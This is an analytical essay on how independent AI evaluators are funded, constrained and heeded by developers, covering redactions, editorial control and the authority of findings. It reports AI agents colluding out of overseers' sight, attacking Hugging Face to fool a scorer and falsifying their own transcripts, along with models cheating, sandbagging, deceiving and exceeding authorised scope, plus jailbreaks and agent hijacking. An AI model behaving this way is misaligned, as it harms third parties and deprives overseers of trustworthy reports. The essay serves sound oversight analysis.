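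The law also required Gujarat's plants to undergo an audit, and the regulator could punish them, whereas an American AI developer that dislikes its assigned auditor can decline to be evaluated at all. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many interchangeable auditors, while AI has a handful of frontier developers and often one or two serious evaluators per subject. Those evaluators mostly joined the field because they worry about AI, which may make them harder to sway than a firm competing on price for routine measurements. It would be a mistake to assume that they understate dangers at anything like the rate found in Gujarat.

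The experiment also changed several things at once, so it can't show how much central payment would have achieved if plants had still picked their auditors and nobody had re-measured anything. Anthropic's long-term preference for pooled or government money addresses only the source of payment.

### Do AI evaluators lean?

Nobody has run such a trial on AI evaluators, and the public record is mixed.

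Critical findings haven't always ended an evaluator's relationship with a developer. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its own warning threshold, and in October Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk staff. METR also reported that Sol frequently cheated, and OpenAI later invited METR in for an embedded assessment. Developers seem to value an evaluator's credibility, at least when regulators, customers and journalists are watching, because a favourable report carries little weight if the evaluator never criticises anyone.

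But these examples come from evaluators whom developers kept inviting. If a company had quietly dropped a critic, or never invited one, there might be no report to count. Outsiders also cannot infer from Goodfire's or METR's presence at OpenAI which other organisations OpenAI considered.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that independence is partly about what happens to an evaluator after an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?" Freedman of Fathom fears that evaluators who depend on large developers for revenue will "start rubber-stamping stuff". Fathom promotes government licensing of evaluators as the solution, so he has an interest in saying this, but the incentive he describes is real. NPR describes an imbalance of power between evaluators and the companies they assess, in a field without uniform rules.

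### The unpaid evaluator

V in the formula stays above zero even though METR refuses fees, because METR exists to discover and publish evidence about the risks of advanced AI, and it can't do that well without seeing the systems that developers keep inside. A consulting firm that loses a client can look for another, but if METR lost access to Anthropic's internal models, no other developer's models could replace them.

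Losing access to companies could eventually hurt METR's finances too. Donors presumably committed $71 million partly because METR has access that most researchers don't. Without that access, METR could still study public models, but donors would be harder to persuade.

A company can also withdraw access more easily than it can withdraw a fee. It has to explain firing a paid auditor in the middle of a contract, but it can let a voluntary pilot end after a few weeks and say that it is reviewing the results. Nobody can then show that criticism in the evaluator's report influenced the decision.

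The effect would probably be subtle. An evaluator is unlikely to invent a clean result to stay on good terms with the company. She might choose "plausible" over "likely", postpone an awkward request to the next round, or study a question the company has already shown it will help with. Each of these decisions can be reasonable, so it would be hard for a reader, or even the evaluator herself, to tell whether fear played a part.

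METR could use its present funding to reduce one form of dependence by paying the ordinary customer price for public models instead of accepting free tokens. This might be expensive, and some donors would rather spend the money on salaries. The more important dependence would remain, because unreleased models and internal records are not sold to customers.

An evaluator's best protection may be that excluding it would embarrass the developer. In September, newspapers covered reports that OpenAI and Anthropic would keep new models from UK AISI. Yet the companies apparently accepted the embarrassment, and few private evaluators would attract as much attention as a government institute. Private evaluators would be better protected if developers gave them access for a fixed term of several years and could end it early only for stated reasons, such as a security breach. A developer could not then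 respond to an unfavourable report by replacing the evaluator before the term ended.

### Pools, levies, assignment and rotation

A pooled fund would break the link between a particular developer's money and a particular report, because developers would pay into the fund and a separate board would hire the evaluators. Brundage has also raised the idea, according to MINT Research. Developers could afford this, since even ten moderate audits a year would cost about $10 million by AVERI's estimates. The weakness is that contributions would be voluntary, so a company that dislikes the board's choices could stop contributing. A board that fears this would have the same reason to be lenient as an evaluator with one big client. The pool may also be fair between companies but too lenient towards the industry as a whole.

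A compulsory levy would prevent developers from threatening to withdraw their funding. Lawmakers could charge each frontier developer according to its revenue or the computing power it uses for training, and distribute the money to evaluators by a fixed formula. The legislature would have to be willing to act, and evaluators would then depend on politicians, who can cut a levy or attach conditions to it. CAISI's recent history illustrates this risk. Writing the formula into law and setting aside money for several years would give politicians fewer chances to interfere than an annual grant would.

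Both ideas address payment but not selection. If a developer can still choose among the evaluators that the pool funds, it can choose the most lenient one.

Assignment by a third body addresses this problem directly, and the Gujarat trial is a reason to take it seriously. But evaluators specialise, so randomly sending SecureBio to look for scheming, or Apollo to check a virology test, would be of little use. The assigning body would have to draw from a short list for each subject, and some lists may have only one name. Developers would also insist on security checks, which they could use to veto evaluators indirectly. A workable rule might let a company reject an assigned team for a written reason that the third body can examine, and then take the next team on the list.

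The simplest remedy to state is rotation, which would bar an evaluator from assessing the same developer for more than a few years running. A team that knows it must leave has less to gain from pleasing the developer. But a new evaluator would spend part of its first assessment learning how the company stores its records. The field is also so small that METR and Apollo might swap developers every few years, and each would still have a reason to please a developer it wanted to return to. At first, it would work better to rotate people than organisations, with a few researchers leaving each team every year while the rest keep the knowledge.

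AI evaluation could probably adopt the Gujarat scheme's re-checks sooner than its other parts. A second evaluator could rerun a random sample of the first one's tests, or read the same transcripts without knowing the first one's conclusions. Unlike Irregular's and UK AISI's separate hacking tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, a planned re-check would use the same tasks and the same version of the model, so any difference in results would come from chance or from the evaluators. It would cost more, and the second team would need the same access, which the developer could refuse.

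## Who controls what evaluators hear and publish

METR takes no fee for its evaluations, but OpenAI still had final approval over what METR published about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR disclosed in a note at the top of its June post that OpenAI's communications and legal team "required review and approval" of the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information.

A developer can have four different powers over an evaluator's report, and people often run them together:

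- seeing the report before publication
- pointing out factual errors
- redacting confidential information
- approving the report or blocking it

Editorial control is the power to decide what a published report says. An evaluator keeps it if the developer can only read the report early, which gives the developer time to prepare a reply but doesn't change the text. The evaluator also keeps it if the developer can point out claimed errors, as long as the evaluator decides whether they are errors. Developers know things about their own systems that outsiders get wrong, so reports would probably be worse without this error check.

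The effect of redaction depends on how much the company can remove. If it can remove only a defined kind of information, such as the size of a model, the evaluator can write freely about everything else. If it can remove anything non-public, it can take out nearly all the evidence in a report on its internal models. The evaluator still controls the report's conclusions but may be unable to show the evidence for them.

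An evaluator that needs a company's approval to publish loses editorial control, even if the company approves every sentence, because the evaluator writes knowing that the company could refuse. METR's post on Sol reported how often the model cheated, so OpenAI evidently allowed METR to publish some embarrassing findings. Readers can't know whether METR left anything out to get OpenAI's approval.

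For the first Frontier Risk Report, the companies cleared non-public information before METR wrote the public version. This procedure was better because a company that clears individual facts at that stage has less chance to shape how the evaluator uses them.

### Six days at OpenAI

The best-documented case is the investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research into the attack on Hugging Face. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to exchange messages during a hacking test in which the company had meant to keep them apart, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. They seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

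According to the timeline in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the researchers agreed on seven questions with OpenAI on 29 July, started work that evening and were due to finish on 31 July. They began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and about 150,000 entries from the agents' message board. They asked for more, and OpenAI supplied about 200 more transcripts and all 1.2 million entries, but the full set of entries arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, the researchers wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions.

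On 3 August, the evaluators proposed a broader set of data that would let them check whether they had seen the whole attack. They also offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gap in the report. OpenAI chose to go ahead without it, saying it would need substantially more time to assemble all the data, and invited them back for 5 and 6 August.

During that second visit, the researchers took a random sample of messages and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the sampled messages concerned the attack, and the researchers could find the author of only three in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then brought the team back for 15 and 16 August and provided about 1,200 transcripts, chosen with a simple keyword search. The final collection of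 about 1,300 transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the activity on the message board.

The researchers learned only on their third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, so that a transcript showed one command when the agent had run another. They found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, and it became one of the report's three main findings. A report based on the two days originally planned would have omitted it, even with no redactions by OpenAI.

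OpenAI deserves credit for confirming that its selection of transcripts was inadequate and then supplying a better one, which it had no obligation to do. But it also decided each time whether the team could return and what the team would receive.

### What OpenAI removed and what METR changed

OpenAI had agreed at the start that the researchers could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. It commented on drafts four times between 2 and 24 August.

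The researchers' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 word-for-word extracts from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, so METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. In one paraphrase, METR warns that it may have misunderstood what the agent was planning, and readers can't check because they can't see the original.

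OpenAI also removed part of an agent's name, some figures and some methodological details. Most importantly, it redacted some context about how it had trained and used what it calls a "highly-persistent internal model", which was behind about 95% of the agents in the attack.

METR marked the cuts in the report where it could agree on wording with OpenAI. According to a statement at the top, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. Marking cuts is good practice because it shows readers where information is missing. The statement doesn't cover the marked cuts, so they may have been important.

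OpenAI's comments went beyond redactions. In response, METR made corrections and edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Corrections and clearer sentences are mostly harmless, but changes to emphasis and tone can affect how worried readers are by the findings. Readers can't compare the drafts, so they can't tell whether METR made a finding less prominent because the draft overstated it or because OpenAI disliked it.

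In a footnote, METR admits that its researchers were "consciously aware" that they might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents. This awareness affected judgement calls while they were drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. METR still stands by its substantive claims.

Few evaluators would have volunteered that they softened their report. Their motive for softening it is respectable, because the public would learn less if a harsh report led other companies to investigate their next incident alone. But readers still don't know what they softened. The same problem would arise with any evaluator that companies can decline to invite, however much editorial control its contract gives it.

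OpenAI also had an advantage in timing. Its own account, published the same day, drew partly on METR's investigation. METR hadn't seen that account in advance and had no mandate to check it.

The agreed scope of seven questions excluded other matters from the start: whether the attack belonged to a broader pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate. OpenAI requested one of the seven, which asked whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the misconduct. That question was reasonable, since the test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to break into in the intended way, but it was also the one most likely to put some of the blame on someone other than OpenAI.

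### The October negotiations

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the contract talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

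The companies feared that evaluators working inside them would take secrets to their rivals. One measure under discussion was to have company employees observe the embedded teams. The observers' presence would presumably make other employees more careful about what they told the evaluators.

Another proposal was to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would cause few problems if it applied only to individuals. If it applied to whole organisations, METR would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and there are too few evaluators for the company it didn't choose to find an equally good one.

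Anthropic replied that Reuters' description didn't apply to all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve their reports while they learned how its models operate and established a working relationship with the company.

There's some sense in this, because a newcomer is more likely to give away a secret without realising it. But it is also less able to resist pressure, and readers have less of a track record to judge it by. Anthropic would decide when the newcomer had earned its freedom, presumably based on reports that Anthropic had approved. An ordinary right of redaction would protect secrets just as well.

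OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that OpenAI had to approve METR's June post on Sol, unless the company had changed its practice in between.

Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Technology companies routinely ask for this term, but its effect depends on how the contract defines "confidential". If the definition covers everything the evaluator sees inside the company, the developer in effect has to approve the report.

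The evaluators had set out their minimum conditions in a public letter in September, which more than 200 researchers signed, including the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for independent control of their findings, broad access to the companies, and protection from retaliation. The request for protection bears most directly on METR's footnote. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence and was a US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

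By mid-October, both companies had said that established evaluators should control their own findings, and even METR had accepted that companies may protect secrets. The two sides still had to settle who decides what counts as a secret and what the evaluator can tell readers when the company removes one.

### Publication terms in the OpenAI pilots

The embedded assessments that OpenAI agreed to in November are the first real test of these positions. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI receives it before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and can appeal a redaction through the same process as a refusal of access.

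Transluce also can't publish any results on internal-only models, although it will have access to at least one. This restricts publication much more than redaction does. OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so if METR had worked under Transluce's terms, it could have published its findings about the few agents that ran on Sol, but not about the other 95%.

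The restriction could also mislead readers. If OpenAI's tests caught deception reliably in released models but missed it in a newer internal one, Transluce's public report could be accurate and still make the tests look better than they are. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would know about the failure, because it will get the unredacted findings.

Apollo will publish two reports, one on whether training rewarded subversion and another on testing, internal use and whether subversive reasoning is detectable. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

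The table compares these terms with the earlier arrangements.

| Report | What the developer can remove or ask to remove | Power to block the rest |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Anything, since it has to approve the text | Yes |
| METR's first Frontier Risk Report | Non-public information it has not cleared | No |
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack | Any non-public information | None described |
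| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on internal-only models | No |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | None described |
| Evaluators new to Anthropic (its October position) | Anything, since it can approve reports | Yes |

Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing information based on conversations with employees unless Apollo verifies the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms that it is correct. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

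If an engineer mentioned over lunch that one of the monitors had been switched off for nine days in October, Apollo could look for a gap in the monitoring records it can access and publish any gap it found as its own finding. If it couldn't access the relevant records, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm what the engineer said.

The rule is reasonable because a published report shouldn't present an engineer's offhand remark as established fact. The engineer may have the dates wrong or be repeating gossip about another team's work. But the rule also lets OpenAI choose which unproven remarks become public. Apollo has the right to report a refusal, but writing that OpenAI had refused to confirm a nine-day outage would reveal the claim it isn't supposed to publish. It would probably have to write something vaguer about monitoring, which few readers would notice.

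Asking for an attestation can also expose the source. If only three people knew about the outage, OpenAI can quickly work out who mentioned it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators need employees to talk to them. During the Hugging Face investigation, the team spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, partly to learn how the company had compiled the data it gave them.

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

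Balesni and Korbak both link their dismissals from OpenAI to their contact with evaluators. In a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He says OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job." He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that researchers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

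OpenAI gave a different account in a 9 October statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said a thorough investigation had found that all three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the breach of trust went "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published" and denied ever having fired anyone for raising concerns. The Wall Street Journal had reported, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

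Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have legal and ethical reasons not to publish the details of a personnel case, and dismissed employees naturally give the version that favours them. Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job includes talking to METR might share something without authorisation, and his managers might be readier to act on it because he had become a nuisance.

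Whichever account is true, other employees have seen OpenAI dismiss its main contact for an evaluator, and they don't know exactly what he is supposed to have done. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to evaluators. Employees will probably say less than the rules allow because they can't be sure where the limit is.

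In their letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the three asked the company to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, though Mowshowitz points out that it would have said so whether or not it meant it. He considers clear rules an important early test.

Useful rules would name the evaluators and the subjects an employee can discuss with them, and would require a record of every document exchanged. With such a record, OpenAI could have shown an independent reviewer what the three had shared, and Korbak could have shown what he had permission to share.

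Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. It hasn't; six weeks later, it signed METR up for an embedded assessment. The November rule on conversations with unlisted employees is clear, but it won't reassure anyone who fears their managers.

### When the secret is the evidence

The case for redacting published reports is that it lets evaluators see more. Rivals read these reports, so a company will show evaluators less if it expects its secrets to be published. Readers lose little from the redactions because they still get the conclusions.

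This works well for most of what OpenAI cut from the Hugging Face report, such as an agent's full name, which nobody outside the company needs. It works less well when the secret is also the evidence of danger. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that secrets and evidence of danger can overlap, and that this leads to arguments and redactions.

The redacted account of how OpenAI trained its highly persistent model is a difficult case. OpenAI described it as a research model not intended for production, and METR understood that it had not been built to demonstrate dangerous behaviour. It is therefore unclear why hundreds of copies of the model joined an attack that they recognised as out of bounds. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why the copies accepted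 assignments from one another, but METR had no mandate to investigate this.

Readers mainly want to know whether the next model will do the same. The danger may have ended when OpenAI restricted access to this model if its training was unusual and meant for a single experiment, but it is much wider if the company trains its products similarly. METR couldn't even investigate whether the model might influence later products indirectly, for example by generating their training data.

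OpenAI's interest in secrecy is probably also genuine. Any competitor would like to know how to train agents that work for days and organise themselves into teams. If the missing passage contains such information, which it may not, the same few sentences would help a rival and help the public judge how worried to be. A rule against redacting findings merely because they are unfavourable wouldn't help in that case, because OpenAI could truthfully say it was protecting a trade secret.

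One solution is for evaluators to publish their conclusions without revealing the company's methods. METR could say whether OpenAI uses, on models it plans to release, the training that probably caused the behaviour. That would tell the public a great deal while revealing very little to competitors. METR's October assessment of Anthropic roughly followed this pattern, with the main conclusions public and most of the best evidence redacted. This approach requires readers to trust the evaluator, and it works only if the evaluator was allowed to investigate the question.

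The full evidence should also go to someone who can act on it and has no stake in keeping it secret. The board committee that will read Transluce's findings is a better choice than the company's executives, but it also has reasons to avoid a scandal. A government institute that already handles classified material would be more independent, if the developer agreed to share the report with it.

Delaying publication is a weaker compromise. A company could release the details after a year, when rivals have probably worked them out anyway, but by then the report would describe a model that nobody uses any more. In the meantime, another developer might adopt the same training without knowing what it had led to at OpenAI.

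If a training method makes agents more willing to join an attack, other developers are the ones who most need the warning, which counts against treating that information as an ordinary trade secret. OpenAI can fairly keep the details of the method private, but it has a much weaker claim to withhold the fact that the method is dangerous. An evaluator should refuse any terms that would let OpenAI withhold that fact.

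## What happens after an evaluator reports a problem

An evaluator with full editorial control can tell the public that a model is dangerous, and the developer can release it anyway. What the developer has to do after receiving a finding depends on the finding's authority, which can take four forms:

- It informs the decision. The developer weighs it with everything else it knows.
- It advises. The evaluator recommends a course of action, which the developer can reject.
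- It must be answered. The developer has to fix the problem or explain in writing why it won't.
- It can stop a release. The developer has to wait until the evaluator or another outside body is satisfied.

Suppose a team gets past a model's biological filters in two hours and tells the developer. That finding informs the developer's decision about whether to launch, and if the team also recommended a delay, it would be giving advice. The developer would have to answer the finding if it owed the team a written reply before launch, and the team could block the launch if its signature were required.

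### What the developers' policies promise

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), outside findings inform the company's own decisions. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the evidence on a model and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees these decisions.

OpenAI also decides whether to involve outsiders. It will have them evaluate a model if it thinks the launch warrants deeper testing, but only "when available and feasible". The advisory group may ask independent experts for their opinions on the evidence, and it considers any they give.

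A finding can still stop a release indirectly. OpenAI has promised not to release a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. In biology, High means the model can meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create a known threat. If SecureBio showed that a new model could do this, OpenAI's rule would require safeguards before launch, but only if OpenAI accepted the finding.

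The April 2025 framework appears to be the latest public version, although eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI was preparing another. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, the level above High. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that Astra had reached Critical in hacking, but still linked to the 2025 version.

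Anthropic gives outsiders a more formal role. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release.

A full external review is compulsory only when a report covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automating research, and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge the conclusions for themselves. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, the power to request a review and to approve the reviewers.

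One way to cross the threshold is for AI progress to double in speed, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. METR's October assessment put the speed-up at Anthropic at 1.9 times and attributed most of it to AI. That is very close to the threshold, though METR and the policy may use slightly different baselines, and Anthropic still decides whether the threshold has been crossed.

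The reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the trust receive it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. The chief executive has already approved the report by then, so their comments may arrive more than a month after the decision. Anthropic wants to move the review earlier. It also usually asks trusted outsiders for feedback before approval.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Since February 2026, the company's commitments to delay have depended partly on what competitors are doing.

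Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) provides for consulting outsiders, including governments, "where appropriate", but leaves Google to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April update, considers the update an improvement overall but criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

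| Developer | When outsiders take part | Who decides | Authority of an outside finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | When OpenAI thinks a launch warrants it and testing is feasible | OpenAI's leadership | Informs |
| Anthropic | Before approval, usually; afterwards, if the policy or the trust requires a review | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Informs or advises; reviewers can publish their disagreement |
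| Google DeepMind | Where Google considers it appropriate | Google | Informs |

None of the three policies appears to oblige the company to answer an outside finding, and none gives an evaluator a veto. Google's policy also lets it accept a risk partly because a similarly capable public model already has few safeguards. OpenAI's lets it lower its safeguards after a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and judge that the overall risk won't meaningfully increase. A company can therefore release a model even after an evaluator has convinced it that the model is dangerous.

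### Findings that led to fixes

In 2025 CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites on a person's behalf. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* reports that, under some conditions, an attacker could have taken remote control during a session and impersonated the user. CAISI combined ordinary software flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions where the agent will read them. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day.

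UK AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent in several rounds. It had access to helpful-only versions of the models and could read the chain of thought of OpenAI's safety monitor. It found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, and OpenAI responded by changing the products, how it enforced its policies, and how it trained its classifiers.

Both institutes also attacked Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Whittaker reports that the institutes got past the filters with ciphers, universal jailbreaks and automated methods for improving an attack. Anthropic fixed particular gaps and also changed the filters' architecture.

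OpenAI and Anthropic made these changes under voluntary arrangements. A vulnerability is easy to act on because the company's engineers can reproduce the attack, then run it again after the fix. The fix may not delay anything, and the company has its own reasons to stop strangers from impersonating its customers. A finding that a model tends to deceive people has none of these advantages. Addressing it may take months of retraining, and nobody can be sure afterwards that the retraining worked.

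Vulnerabilities can remain after a developer tries to fix them. In 2026, UK AISI reported jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol and expected to find more even after OpenAI had worked to block them. That summer, METR and Redwood also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring in a pilot review. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, but the evaluators had not verified this.

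Outside evaluators exist to check companies' claims, including the claim that a problem has been fixed. A finding should therefore stay open until someone outside the company has repeated the test.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

The best-known case of an evaluator advising against a release is also from 2025. Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to release an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 after finding a record level of strategic deception in it.

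Anthropic released a later version of Opus 4 in May. In a narrow sense, this followed Apollo's advice not to release the early snapshot, but Anthropic might never have planned to release that snapshot, so outsiders can't tell how much difference Apollo made. Apollo's list of assessments mentions only the early snapshot, so readers had to rely on Anthropic's assurance that further training had reduced the deception.

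Advice about a checkpoint no longer applies once the developer trains a new one, even if the new one has the same fault. Apollo's advice would have had more influence if Anthropic had been required to give Apollo the release candidate and enough time to repeat the tests.

### Releases that went ahead

Developers have released several models even though outside testing was short, late or inconclusive. METR's report on GPT-4o came about three months after the launch. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. Apollo found evidence that the snapshot it tested deliberately underperformed on some tests, and strong evidence that it recognised them as tests. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 after Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of it. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol although METR could not reliably measure its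 time horizon.

These decisions may have been right, since the companies had their own tests and METR had other grounds for judging that Sol would not fully automate AI research. But if an inconclusive result never delays a launch, a developer has little reason to give evaluators the time or access they need to reach a conclusion.

The opposite default would also cause problems, because a slow evaluator, or one whose tests had become too easy, could hold up a harmless model for months. A better rule would be to treat a model as having a dangerous ability until somebody can rule it out, and to require the matching safeguards. OpenAI already has a similar rule for sandbagging. If a model may be hiding what it can do, the company must find a way to test around this or assume a conservative upper bound on its abilities.

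Testing did stop one major release in 2026. In September, OpenAI shelved the public launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in OpenAI's internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed that the company had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

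No outside evaluator's finding is publicly known to have stopped the release of a finished model. Outsiders may find fewer serious problems because they see less, or companies may quietly fix the problems before anyone hears of them. Timing probably matters too. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. An evaluator who reports before the first review can affect how the company trains and uses the model, while one who reports a week before launch is asking executives to cancel a planned release.

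### From a clean test to a safe model

An evaluator's finding no problem shows that a model is safe only if the tests covered the danger and were good enough to reveal it. The developer must also release the version that the evaluator tested, with the same safeguards, and people must use it in roughly the ways the evaluator assumed.

How much a clean result should reassure anyone depends mostly on how likely the test was to catch the problem. Let d be the probability, before testing, that the model has some dangerous tendency, and let s be the chance that the test reveals it if it's there. If the test never raises a false alarm, the probability that the danger remains after a clean result is:

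d(1 − s) / (1 − ds)

Suppose d is 20% and an evaluator truthfully reports finding nothing. The probability that the problem exists falls to about 2% if the test catches it 90% of the time, but only to about 15% if the test catches it 30% of the time. For scheming, nobody knows s, the rate at which a test catches the problem, and it falls if models recognise the tests.

OpenAI treats any one-time measurement of a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do, because they keep finding better ways to use it.

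The exact wording of a clean result also matters. In December 2025, Apollo Research judged GPT-5.2 unlikely to be capable of causing catastrophic harm through scheming, meaning the model probably couldn't cause such harm even if it tried. Apollo's 2026 conclusions on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol sound just as reassuring, but they only compare those models with earlier ones.

A series of such comparisons can hide a gradual increase in risk. If each new model were 20% riskier than the last, evaluators might find no substantial difference each time, yet the fifth successor would be about two and a half times as risky as the original. Apollo reduces this problem by comparing a new model with several earlier ones, but those models are all fairly recent.

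### The charge of false assurance

Some critics think outside tests can do harm by lending developers credibility they haven't earned. Mother Jones makes this kind of charge about OpenAI's embedded assessments, criticizing OpenAI and the assessors for calling the work "collaborations" towards shared standards when the company decides much of what the assessors may see. OpenAI has been open about wanting the credibility, writing in 2025 that it invited outside experts "to foster trust in the depth of our capability evaluations".

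The tests would do harm on balance only if readers mistook an evaluator's involvement for approval, overlooking the limits of the evaluation, and would have been more cautious without the tests. The mistake is quite likely, since a list of respected names is easier to remember than a caveat deep in a system card. There is less reason to believe that readers would have been more cautious, because in 2023 and 2024 developers released models with hardly any specialist outside testing and people used them anyway.

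The objection is more convincing when applied to lawmakers, who might put off regulation because evaluators seem to be handling the problem. But work by outside evaluators can also alarm people. According to NPR, a recent report, apparently by METR, on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own development raised concern about how close companies are to AI that builds its successors. Some people in the field want new regulation against that practice.

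Evaluators reply that they don't certify models as safe and often publicise the limits of their own work. METR rejected the description of its first tests as audits. In September 2026 Apollo Research argued that testing a final checkpoint, which had been much of its own business, was not enough for a meaningful safety assessment. Its refusal to assess Opus 4.6 was a stronger reply, because it gave Anthropic no favourable conclusion to quote. Apollo Research also has the right to explain the limits of its OpenAI pilot publicly. It calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the agreement.

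This answers the criticism that evaluators mislead the public, but not the criticism that developers quote them selectively. OpenAI, for example, left SecureBio's result on Sol's safeguards out of the system card. A simple remedy would be for each evaluator to write a short summary, including what it couldn't test, and for the developer to agree in advance to publish the summary unchanged.

### Reviewing the developer's own argument

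METR also reviews developers' own risk assessments and publishes its disagreements. These reviews are less likely to create false assurance than a test result alone, because readers can compare the company's claim with an outsider's opinion of it.

Under Anthropic's policy, reviewers receive a nearly unredacted Risk Report. They judge whether it contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, and which of its main claims are wrong, and they recommend ways to reduce the risk. They also assess the redactions in the public version, including whether these hide anything relevant to the reviewers' disagreements. Reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

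The policy also bars the reviewing organisation and the people who carry out the review from having a financial interest in Anthropic. Reviewers may not have close personal relationships with its staff, and Anthropic should avoid any team whose success depends entirely on continued work for AI companies.

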